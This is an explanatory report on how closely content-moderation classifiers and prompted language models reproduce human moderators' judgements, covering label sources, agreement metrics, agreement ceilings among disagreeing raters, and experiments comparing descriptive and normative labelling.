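# How closely models trained on human moderation decisions reproduce human judgement

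## What the models learn from and what it means to match a moderator

Content moderation means checking what users post on an online service against its rules, and removing or hiding whatever breaks them. Social networks, video apps, forums and news sites with comment sections all do it. Paid reviewers and volunteers do part of the work, and software does a growing part. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, described how this automation developed. Spam filters and keyword lists came first, Facebook wrote about using artificial intelligence against extremist content in 2017, and in 2020 the pandemic suddenly left platforms with far fewer reviewers. The automation they adopted at that time became permanent.

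Engineers build much of this software by training a model to reproduce decisions that human moderators have made, or labels that stand in for those decisions. The platform then applies the model to posts that no person has looked at. Whether that works depends on how often the model gives the answer a person would have given, and on whether it still agrees as often when the posts or the rules change.

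### From a post to a decision

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual moderation process, based on talks with six providers, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. When a user uploads something, software compares it with databases of material already known to break the service's rules and blocks copies. Anything else goes live, typically within seconds. A user or an outside organisation may then report the post, or a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) may flag it. Reported and flagged posts wait in a queue for a human moderator, who compares them with the written policy and removes them or leaves them up. Users can normally appeal against the removal of their posts, and a reviewer then upholds the decision or restores the post.

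If the classifier's confidence is high enough, a service may remove a post before it reaches the moderators' queue, which is common for spam. TikTok's *Content moderation* describes automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, while moderators handle cases where context matters.

The written policy that moderators apply is usually longer than the public rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, report that TikTok's guidelines for a single issue often contain dozens of items and tens of thousands of words. Companies write this much so that hundreds of reviewers will make consistent decisions. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, observe that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion and intend the policies as black-and-white codes. Reviewers may still know the purpose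 of a rule, since Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, for example, includes the rationale behind the company's policies. On Reddit, volunteer moderators enforce the rules of their own community while the company's staff enforce the rules of the whole site, so a comment that one community allows can violate the rules of another.

### Three sources of labels

A label is a recorded answer for an item, such as "violates" or "does not violate". A reference label is one used to score a model. Labels come from three sources, and each source omits something the decision-maker knew or should have known.

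The cheapest source of training data is the moderation log, which records what a platform's moderators and bots removed or approved. Meta says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. The decisions in a log are real ones, made under the rules in force and carried out on actual posts. But, as Ofcom points out, moderators see only what users or classifiers have referred to them, so a post that is still up may have passed review or may never have been looked at. If engineers count every surviving post as acceptable, they build the platform's past oversights into the model. Today's classifier also helps choose which posts people review, and those reviews become training data for its successor. Some platforms have people label samples of live content, which can weaken this feedback loop.

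Logs also contain little context. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The Markup in *How automated content moderation works even when it doesn't work* (2024) that he could barely see anything beyond the post itself. If someone spelled out a racial slur across a series of images, a moderator looking at one of them could not tell. The full thread and facts about the poster were usually missing too. By contrast, a volunteer who knows a community's regulars may base a decision on last week's quarrel, but the log records only one comment and one action. A model trained on that entry can only attribute the removal to the words of the comment. Logs can also include entries made by bots, which record no human judgement.

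The second source is reviewers whom a company trains on a written policy and pays to label material separately from live enforcement. Chen and colleagues report that at TikTok, one annotator labels each video where the guideline is clear, and quality staff recheck a random sample. For more subjective matters, such as sexually suggestive content, two annotators work independently and a third breaks ties. The company can choose which videos annotators see, so the sample need not consist of reported posts. The final label doesn't record doubt, so a video on which two annotators outvoted a third gets the same label as one that nobody hesitated over. Annotators also judge the video against the guideline without considering the account's past behaviour. The guidelines often change monthly, so the labels go out of date.

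The third source is crowd workers, who label items online for small payments, generally with short instructions and no training in any platform's policy. The best-known collection of this kind is Civil Comments, a public set of comments from news sites that developers have used to train classifiers. Several people rated each comment for toxicity. Crowd workers often label without reference to a platform's rule, so a rater may call a comment toxic without judging whether it violates a particular policy. Some projects ask whether a feature is present, which produces a descriptive label, while others ask whether a post breaks a rule, which produces a normative one. The surrounding thread can be missing here too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has language models label replies from Civil Comments with and without the comment being answered, since a reply can read quite differently next to the remark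 that provoked it.

### How a classifier turns labels into decisions

A trained classifier is a model fitted to many past human decisions or labels. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) describe how one is built in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a study that Ofcom commissioned. A policy team writes or changes a rule, and data scientists gather labelled examples of content that falls under it. Software converts each example into numbers, which the model combines into a prediction using adjustable weights. The training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this until the error stops falling. The data scientists then test the model on examples that they kept out of the training. For their trained classifiers, Chen and colleagues used between one and five million labelled videos per issue, about a tenth of which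 were violations.

The model gives each post a score *p* between 0 and 1. A common measure of error is −ln *p* if the post is labelled "violates" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not. For a post labelled "violates", the error is 1.20 at a score of 0.3 but only 0.11 at a score of 0.9, so training pushes the score up. If the data contain 100 posts that the model cannot tell apart, and moderators removed 70 of them, the score with the lowest total error for that group is 0.70. A post's score is therefore, at best, an estimate of how often moderators removed posts that the model cannot distinguish from it, and does not show why they removed them.

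The platform sets a threshold to turn a score into an action. With the same model, the post that scored 0.70 comes down if the threshold is 0.6 but stays up if it is 0.8. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes separate systems for the two steps. One predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and another determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

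A model makes a false positive error when it flags a post whose reference label is "acceptable", and a false negative error when it passes a post whose reference label is "violation". Lowering the threshold for flagging posts reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. A false positive silences an author, whereas a false negative exposes readers to the post. Because both errors are defined relative to the reference label, a model that judges a post correctly is still marked wrong if the moderator who labelled it made a mistake.

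Many systems use two thresholds. Chen and colleagues accept a model's label when its confidence is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and send the remaining posts to human reviewers. Winder and colleagues note that a developer could widen this "unsure" band at will and claim a perfect moderation rate, because the reviewers would handle the difficult posts. An agreement rate for the posts a model decided alone therefore means little without the share it left to reviewers.

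A model's link to human decisions can also be less direct than it appears. The labels that TikTok's system accepts are used to train smaller, faster models that work on live videos, not to remove anything directly. Those smaller models therefore partly imitate another model's imitation of the annotators.

### Models that receive the rule as text

A prompted language model is a general model that receives rules or examples at the time of use and returns a moderation decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a conventional classifier, which is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the labelled violations have in common. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer supplies the policy and the post together, and the model returns a conclusion along with a written chain of reasoning. The developer can change the rule by editing the text, whereas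 a classifier would need new labels and retraining. The language model needs more computing and responds more slowly, so a platform may run a small classifier over everything and pass only selected posts to the larger model. Meta uses language models in a similar supporting role, and Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes it as saying that they give a second opinion on some content before the company acts.

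Some systems use past moderation decisions as precedents, in addition to rules or instead of them. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes one with a library of decided cases. When a new post arrives, the system retrieves similar cases and counts each one as a vote if its similarity to the post reaches a set minimum.

The two kinds of model overlap somewhat. OpenAI trained its internal policy-reading model by rewarding it for reproducing the correct judgements of human experts, so human decisions shaped how it applies the rule in its prompt. It still differs from a classifier fitted to one platform's removals, and results for one kind do not carry over to the other.

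### Same decision, different judgement

An invented post on a town's residents' forum reads, "Everyone to 14 Mill Lane tonight. Bring bricks, you cowards." The forum bans threats, private addresses and abuse. One moderator removes the post as a call to attack a house, though she hesitates and nearly passes it to a colleague. Another removes it because it gives a home address. A trained classifier scores it at 0.93, mainly because moderators nearly always removed past posts containing "you cowards" as abuse, and the forum's software removes it.

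On this post the model matches the human's decision, meaning that it gives the same output on the same item. To match the human's judgement, it would also have to respond to the same considerations, be uncertain about the same cases and change its answer for the same reasons. Here it does none of these. The two moderators do not match each other in judgement either, so any standard for a judgement match has to specify whose judgement is meant, and it is unfair to expect a model to reproduce a shared judgement that the moderators do not have.

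Platforms mostly test whether a model makes the same decisions as human reviewers. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This comparison measures performance, which Winder and colleagues warn does not explain why a model decided as it did. Testing only decisions can still be reasonable. If companies write their policies as codes and tell reviewers to set aside their own views, the decision is what they want reproduced, and matching it may be enough for familiar content under a stable rule.

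New kinds of content weaken that case. Both moderators would still remove the Mill Lane post if it didn't include "you cowards", but the classifier's score may fall below the threshold. If the post said "Sign the petition, you cowards", the moderators may keep it and the classifier may remove it. If the test set contains few posts of either sort, these disagreements will barely affect the rate of decision match. Purpose can matter even when the content is identical. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, from a professional association for people who do this work, gives the example of material that a human rights group uses to document war crimes and a terrorist organisation uses as propaganda. A moderator who removed the propaganda because of its purpose would have no reason to remove the documentation, but a system that matches the images would treat both the same way.

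A change of rules raises a similar difficulty. If the forum lifts its ban on addresses, the first moderator still has a reason for removal but the second does not. If the log records only "removed", an engineer can't tell which old entries depended on the abandoned rule. The library in *Case as Judge* stores a rationale with each case so that moderators can update it when the policy changes. They use typical examples to find related cases, then revise the labels and rationales that the change affects. A prompted language model receives the new text at once, but a tester has to check whether its decisions then change as the moderators' do.

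*Article 17*, a guide to that provision of the European Union's Digital Services Act, explains that hosting services must tell affected users what action they took and why, which facts they relied on and whether they used automation. Suppose the author of the Mill Lane post appeals and points to the thread, in which neighbours had agreed to rebuild an elderly man's garden wall and some were pulling out because of the rain. The first moderator would restore the post, but the second would not, because it still contains the address. The classifier, whose only input is the text of the post, would return 0.93 again. If the forum had told the author that he had made a threat, he would have used his appeal to answer a charge that had nothing to do with the removal.

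## Measuring agreement when moderators disagree with each other

Most tests of moderation models begin by counting the posts on which the model and the moderators made the same decision. Developers can turn that count into several scores, and a model can do very well on one and badly on another. Every score also depends on who supplied the reference labels, because moderators often disagree about the same post, and the model's decision cannot match all of theirs when they do.

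### From counts to scores

Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts and remove 50. A model reviews the same posts and removes 60, including 40 that the moderators also removed.

| | Moderators removed | Moderators kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model kept | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 40 posts that both removed are true positives (TP), and the 930 that both kept are true negatives (TN). The model alone removed 20, the false positives (FP), and the moderators alone removed 10, the false negatives (FN). Four common scores follow from these counts:

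- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all posts = 970 / 1,000 = 97.0%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 60 = 0.67
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 0.80
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Precision is the share of the model's removals that the moderators also made. Recall is the share of the moderators' removals that the model also made. F1 is an average of the two that lies closer to the lower one, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

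A model that removes nothing agrees with the moderators on the 950 posts they kept, so its accuracy is 95%, only two points lower, though its recall is 0. When violations are rare, accuracy mostly reflects posts that nobody would have removed.

Recall in this example is calculated from only 50 posts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting such intervals together with an analysis of where the disagreements occur.

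These four scores also depend on the threshold a classifier's output must reach for a post to be removed. ROC AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable post. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

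A classifier can have a high ROC AUC but poor precision. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier trained on the Civil Comments toxicity labels and found a ROC AUC of 0.973. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 0.527, so nearly half of the comments it flagged were acceptable according to the reference labels.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own removal rate but chose posts at random. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

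κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the example, the moderators remove 5% of posts and the model removes 6%. By chance they would both remove 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of posts and both keep 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71. For the model that removes nothing, chance agreement is 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

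Kappa depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that break the rules. If moderators removed only 5 posts in 1,000, and the model still found 80% of them and wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable posts as before, its accuracy would rise slightly to 97.8%. But its precision would fall to 0.16 and its kappa to 0.26. ROC AUC would not change, provided the model's scores within each group were distributed as before. A test set with many violations can therefore make a model look far more precise than it will be on live posts.

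Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa measures it among several raters and bases chance agreement on all their labels pooled. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it works even when raters skip some items or answer on a scale. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example these are 3.0% and 10.4%, so alpha is 0.71, the same as kappa.

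Other coefficients calculate chance agreement differently. PABAK, which sets it at one half, gives 0.94 for the same table, and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.97. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) shows the effect with simulated annotators who each get 10% of labels wrong. As one answer became very common or very rare, the kappa-like measure fell, the measure based on AC1 rose and the one based on PABAK stayed constant, although the error rate did not change.

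Researchers nevertheless often attach verbal labels to these numbers. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adopts a scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". The model in the example would drop from substantial to fair because violations became rarer, even though its decisions got no worse on any kind of post. *Multi-Label Agreement* advises against universal labels like these.

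### The agreement ceiling

So far this report has treated moderators as if they all gave the same answer. If five raters judge each of 1,000 comments, they might be unanimous on 600 and split three to two on the other 400. Projects that need one reference label per comment usually use the majority's answer, so a model that always predicts that answer scores 100%.

However, the five raters made 5,000 individual judgements. The model agrees with all 3,000 on the unanimous comments and 1,200 of the 2,000 on the split ones, or 84% in total. This is the agreement ceiling, the highest score that any model giving one answer per comment could reach against these raters' individual judgements. In general, if *p* is the share of raters who chose the most popular answer to an item, a model can match at most *p* of the judgements on that item, and the ceiling is the average of *p* over all items.

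The ceiling is higher than the raters' rate of agreement with each other. On a three-to-two split, only four of the ten pairs of raters agree, so two randomly chosen raters agree on 76% of the 1,000 comments. A model that agrees with individual raters 80% of the time would beat the typical rater, but it could do so just by avoiding minority answers, without understanding the comments any better.

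Even a score of 100% against the majority label depends on which raters were on the panel. If 60% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, the majority of a second panel of five would call it non-toxic about 32% of the time. If the second panel reversed the majority at that rate on all 400 split comments, a model that reproduced the first panel's majority perfectly would match the second panel's on only about 87% of the 1,000 comments.

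A moderation log usually holds one decision per post, so it doesn't show how often moderators would disagree about the same post. That disagreement limits a model's agreement with the log just as it limits agreement with single raters, but nobody can calculate the limit from the log alone. The limit also applies only if the model doesn't know who is judging. If the log names the moderators, a model could learn that one is strict and another lenient, and then match more of their decisions than a model that sees only the posts.

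*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues for scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results. It also proposes a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgement performs as well as the classifier. A result of three would mean that a platform could replace the classifier with a panel of three people without lowering the score on that test.

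### The disagreement deconvolution

Some labels reflect slips rather than opinions. A rater may misread a comment, click the wrong button or answer differently on another day. If a tester treats these labels as considered opinions, the estimated ceiling on a model's score will be too low. Gordon and colleagues developed the disagreement deconvolution to separate slips from opinions before scoring a model.

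The primary label is the answer a rater would give most often if she judged the same item attentively many times with no memory of her earlier answers. The flip probability, *f*, is the chance that a recorded label differs from the rater's primary label.

To estimate *f*, they use cases in which the same person labelled the same item twice. With two possible answers, her answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

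*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

The Civil Comments toxicity data include 100,696 repeated labels, but few comments have enough repeated labels for a separate estimate. Gordon and colleagues therefore grouped comments into 20 bands by how the raters had split. In the band where 55% to 60% of labels were the same, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an *f* of about 0.176.

The recorded split can then be corrected. If a share *p*\* of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the recorded share will be *p* = (1 − *f*)*p*\* + *f*(1 − *p*\*), so *p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). With *f* = 0.176, a comment that six of ten raters called toxic has a corrected share of (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The minority shrinks because some of its labels were probably slips. If *f* is larger than the minority's share, the minority disappears and the result is the same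 as a majority vote.

The tester then draws about ten labels for each comment in the corrected proportions and treats each one as a separate correct answer. The model still makes one prediction per comment, which the tester compares with every label drawn. The tester can then calculate any of the usual scores, and Gordon and colleagues call the results "disagreement-adjusted".

Finally, they replace the model with an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. The oracle is always right when scored against majority labels, so its adjusted score shows how much disagreement remains in the data.

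| Task | Score | Oracle, labels as recorded | Oracle, after removing estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Object recognition | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The paper's headline result is that the ROC AUC of the best published toxicity model at the time falls from 0.95 against majority labels to 0.73 after correction. The score of the classifier that Gordon and colleagues tested themselves fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The score for object recognition fell about nine points from perfect, a substantial loss but smaller than those on the social tasks, and the score for word meanings fell by almost nothing.

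Most of the fall for toxicity comes from missed "toxic" judgements. The oracle's recall was 0.494, so more than half of the individual "toxic" judgements concerned comments that the majority had found acceptable. Recall and ROC AUC together imply that the oracle matched about 97% of the "not toxic" judgements. A platform that follows the majority will rarely remove a comment that most people would keep, but it will leave up many comments that someone finds toxic.

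The oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73 is better read as the score of a perfect majority vote than as a limit on all models. Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, because ROC AUC measures ranking. The oracle gives the same output for a comment that two of five raters called toxic as for one that none did, so a classifier that ranked the first comment above the second could exceed 0.73.

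The classifiers tested in 2021 are outdated, so their scores do not show how well current systems perform. But the oracle's score depends only on the comments, the raters and the method of correction, so a better model would not raise it. A clearer question or more context for the raters might.

### How far to trust the correction

The result depends on *f*, but few studies report the data needed to estimate it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported asking the same people twice. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before asking again.

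Where no repeated labels existed, Gordon and colleagues estimated *f* using a technique from recommender systems that predicts each person's answer from those of similar people. They counted its errors as flips. On the toxicity data, where they could try both methods, the average *f* was 0.163 with this method and 0.122 with repeated labels, and the oracle's ROC AUC was 0.806 instead of 0.734. The credibility figure in the table was estimated with this method from only 50 articles.

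A further check of the correction used 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, with that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Compared with scoring against the recorded labels, the correction brought accuracy 27.4% closer to the value calculated from these answers and ROC AUC 35.5% closer, which left most of the gap in both.

Several assumptions could explain part of what remains. The method gives all comments in a band the same flip probability, although some may confuse people more than others. It also assumes that each rater has one dominant opinion, but a torn rater might accept either decision. The people who labelled the data may differ from the platform's users. Because every rater counts equally, a group with few raters has little influence on the score, even when a comment is aimed at that group.

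### More recent ceilings

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) calculated how much the ceiling on a model's agreement with human raters depends on the method used to estimate it. One dataset contains 10,753 tweets, each marked as offensive or not by five people. Without any correction, the recorded splits imply that a model must disagree with at least 17.3% of individual judgements. But small panels can miss disagreement. If 20% of people would find a tweet offensive, five raters will still unanimously call it inoffensive about a third of the time. Correcting for this raises the minimum error to 21.2%, while removing estimated rater noise from the original figure lowers it to 13.7%.

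The ceiling for these tweets is therefore between about 79% and 86%. An existing offensiveness classifier, not trained on this dataset, disagreed with 33.2% of the judgements. Depending on the method, between 41% and 64% of that error was unavoidable, so a better model could remove at most 36% to 59% of it.

The uncertainty is much larger with fewer raters. On a collection of emotion labels with about three raters per text, Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ran from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier made less error than the supposed minimum, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimated minimum is wrong. Anyone who claims that a moderation model has reached the human limit should say how they estimated that limit and from how many raters.

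Finer scales produce more disagreement. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four moderation datasets in which people rated hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence on four- or five-point scales. On average, 26% to 47% of raters did not choose the most common answer to an item. All raters agreed on 36% of the items in the violence data, but on only 0.5% in the offensiveness data, where each item had about 32 raters. Many of these differences may be a single point on the scale, and they would disappear if the platform only needed to know whether to remove the post.

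### Majority labels and soft labels

Disagreement also affects what a model learns. A majority label records a three-to-two vote as "toxic", while a soft label keeps the proportions, 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic. If 60% of people would call each of a set of comments toxic, and a classifier cannot tell the comments apart, soft labels push its score for them towards 0.60. Majority labels from five-person panels push the score towards 0.68, and with very large panels it would approach 1. Majority labels therefore make the score overstate how much people agree, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier removes the comments in every case.

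This may be why soft labels did so little to improve accuracy in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), which compared three trained classifiers on HateXplain. In this dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. The classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the posts where the workers had agreed and 58% of those where they had disagreed. Training on soft labels gave almost the same figures. A classifier with a separate output for each frequent annotator reached 83% and 55%, though averaging those outputs may have obscured the differences between annotators that it had learned. When it confused hate speech with offensive language, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-trained classifier.

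The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which makes it possible to check for carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some workers called hate speech and others called offensive, with nobody choosing "normal". These posts made up 42.6% of the disputed ones in the test set. Among pairs of workers who chose different labels for them, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They had apparently noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate speech. These disputes would not affect decisions on a platform that removes both hate speech and offensive language.

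Some benchmarks include only items on which people agreed. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of general text-and-image models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, on social media posts. The larger models tended to do best on posts where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. A platform relying on such a benchmark would have chosen the largest model and expected too much of it.

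A platform can instead use disagreement to decide which posts a person should review. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained a classifier to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators set how much predicted disagreement sends a comment to review. Training such a system takes many labels, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, several times as many as most of these datasets have.

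### Agreement among moderators

Dutta and colleagues found that experienced annotators agreed with each other only modestly more than crowd workers did. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.136 among the original Civil Comments raters. Two small groups of annotators with experience of subjective material rated 50 of the comments and reached 0.27 and 0.40, and the group with more years of experience had the lower score. These annotators were not moderators enforcing a community's rules.

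Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, surveyed moderators and had them judge comments from a science forum. Lucas (2019), in *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, identifies the forum as Reddit's science community. Citing this work, Gordon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for comments that two moderators had judged, and disagreement on 29% of removed posts.

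*Venire* (2024), which presents a system for sending difficult cases to a panel of moderators, reports a disagreement rate of 23% for the same study. The two percentages are compatible if moderators disagreed on 23% of all the comments and on 29% of those that at least one moderator would have removed. With a kappa of 0.46, this would mean that roughly 69% of the moderators' verdicts were removals. The sample would then have contained a far higher proportion of violations than most forums do, so its kappa would not be comparable with one from ordinary traffic.

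If the two moderators did agree on 77% of the comments, a model could match at most 88.5% of their individual verdicts, because it must contradict one of them on each comment in the other 23%. Moderators also disagree in live moderation. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that moderators disputed one in seven cases on 24 Reddit communities.

### Whose judgement sets the ceiling

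The disagreement deconvolution measures how many people would agree with a decision, which may not be what a platform wants to measure. If the platform intends its policy as a code, then when two reviewers decide the same post differently, at least one of them has misapplied the rule. A model should then be compared with the decision that the rule requires, perhaps as settled by a senior reviewer. A model that always reached that decision would be right even when 16% of individual reviewers' judgements went the other way.

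Public opinion can be a poor guide to what moderators do. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) compared users' opinions with moderators' decisions in a Reddit debating community. Users largely supported the written rules, but the correlation between their opinions and the moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was barely higher when users tried to predict what the moderators would do. A model that matched these users' opinions would often contradict the moderators.

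The objection is strongest for rules that have a definite answer, such as a ban on posting home addresses. It is weaker when a rule depends on words like "demeaning", since the senior reviewer has to decide what counts and another might decide differently. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech hardly improved their agreement. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon adds that stricter definitions may lead people to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This would make their labels a poor measure of opinion, though the labels could still be used to test whether reviewers apply a policy.

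Under either view, a tester can have several moderators independently apply the rule to the same sample, then report how often they agree with each other alongside how often the model agrees with them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for prompted language models on text-labelling tasks, without assuming that the human labels are correct. Agreement between models and people closely followed agreement among the people, and was lower on tasks that people labelled less consistently. A model that scores 90% on nudity and 75% on harassment may therefore be doing equally well on both, if moderators agree with each other that much less about harassment.

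## Labelling experiments: asking for facts and asking for verdicts

The answer a rater gives also depends on the question. A crowd worker can say whether a comment contains obscene language without knowing any forum's rules, and a developer can then apply a rule that counts obscene comments as violations. The same labels can serve several forums and remain usable when a rule changes. But this approach assumes that people asked about the feature and people asked about the violation would flag the same comments. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that people flag more items when they are asked only to describe them. Classifiers trained on the descriptions were also harsher than people who judged violations directly.

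### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code lists three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Features that break it | Context given to one group |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Suitable for an office or school |
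| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | Healthy and wholesome |
| Pets | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | Not out of place in small indoor spaces |
| Comments | Negative about race, gender, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threatening; obscene | Respectful |

Features such as "large" leave room for opinion, but none of them requires a guess about someone's intentions or any specialist knowledge.

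The researchers collected 2,000 items for each code, using photographs for the first three codes and comments from the Civil Comments collection for the fourth. They chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each of three conditions, twenty workers labelled each item, and nobody took part in more than one condition for the same code.

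In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The descriptive-with-context condition used the same questions as the descriptive condition and added the context in the table, such as whether a comment was "respectful", but still did not reveal the rule.

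### The size and direction of the gap

Descriptive labels produced more violations than normative labels under all four codes. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap in either direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. These figures are harder to interpret because two panels of 20 people would differ somewhat even if they answered the same question. If 20% of all workers would call an item a violation, two such panels would differ by about 10 points on average. The consistent excess of violations in the descriptive condition, which was statistically significant under every code, is better evidence because chance does not favour one direction.

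When the researchers tested each item separately, the two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to one item in 20 when there is no real difference, so the figure for comments could be due to chance. The test could also miss small shifts in many comments. If ten of 20 workers flagged a comment in one condition and 13 of 20 in the other, it would not detect the 15-point gap. The evidence that the question matters for text comes from the average over 2,000 comments rather than from tests of individual comments.

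An item counted as contentious if at least 20% of its descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meals, the share with a significant difference between the conditions rose to 63.3%. Comments showed the opposite pattern. The conditions differed significantly on 4.9% of uncontentious comments and 3.5% of all comments, so the share among contentious comments must have been below 3.5%.

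### Rival explanations

Part of the gap could arise even if both groups were equally lenient. The descriptive group answered three questions about each item, and a single "yes" made it a violation, while the normative group gave one verdict. Suppose an item has none of the three features, and a worker wrongly marks each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the item becomes a violation 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. A worker with the same error rate on a single verdict flags it 10% of the time. The difference is 17 points, about as large as the gaps for meals and pets.

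The any-of-three rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the descriptive group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the normative group did, and the rule does not affect those answers. It can still magnify a small difference. If one group marks each of three independent features on 12% of items and the other on 10%, the rule turns a 2-point difference into one of about 5 points.

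The comparison of individual features also has a weakness. Workers in the normative condition marked features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, so someone who had cleared a comment may have been reluctant to call it obscene. In that case, the lenient verdicts would have lowered the feature counts. An experimenter could test this by having another group read the code and mark only the features.

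Giving workers context without the rule did not remove the difference between descriptive and normative labels, which remained significant on average under every code. Context could have mattered because someone may judge a skirt differently when she has an office in mind. For meals and pets, it made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, where workers were asked to think about respectfulness, it increased the share of comments whose descriptive labels differed significantly from the normative ones from about 4% to 10%.

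The order of the questions was another possible cause. In an older experiment that Balagopalan and colleagues cite, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that he committed the act. The researchers therefore varied whether they asked for the verdict before or after the features, and found no significant difference in the verdicts. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it broke the code, made no significant difference either. They ran both checks on a subsample, so they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one large enough to explain the gaps for meals and pets.

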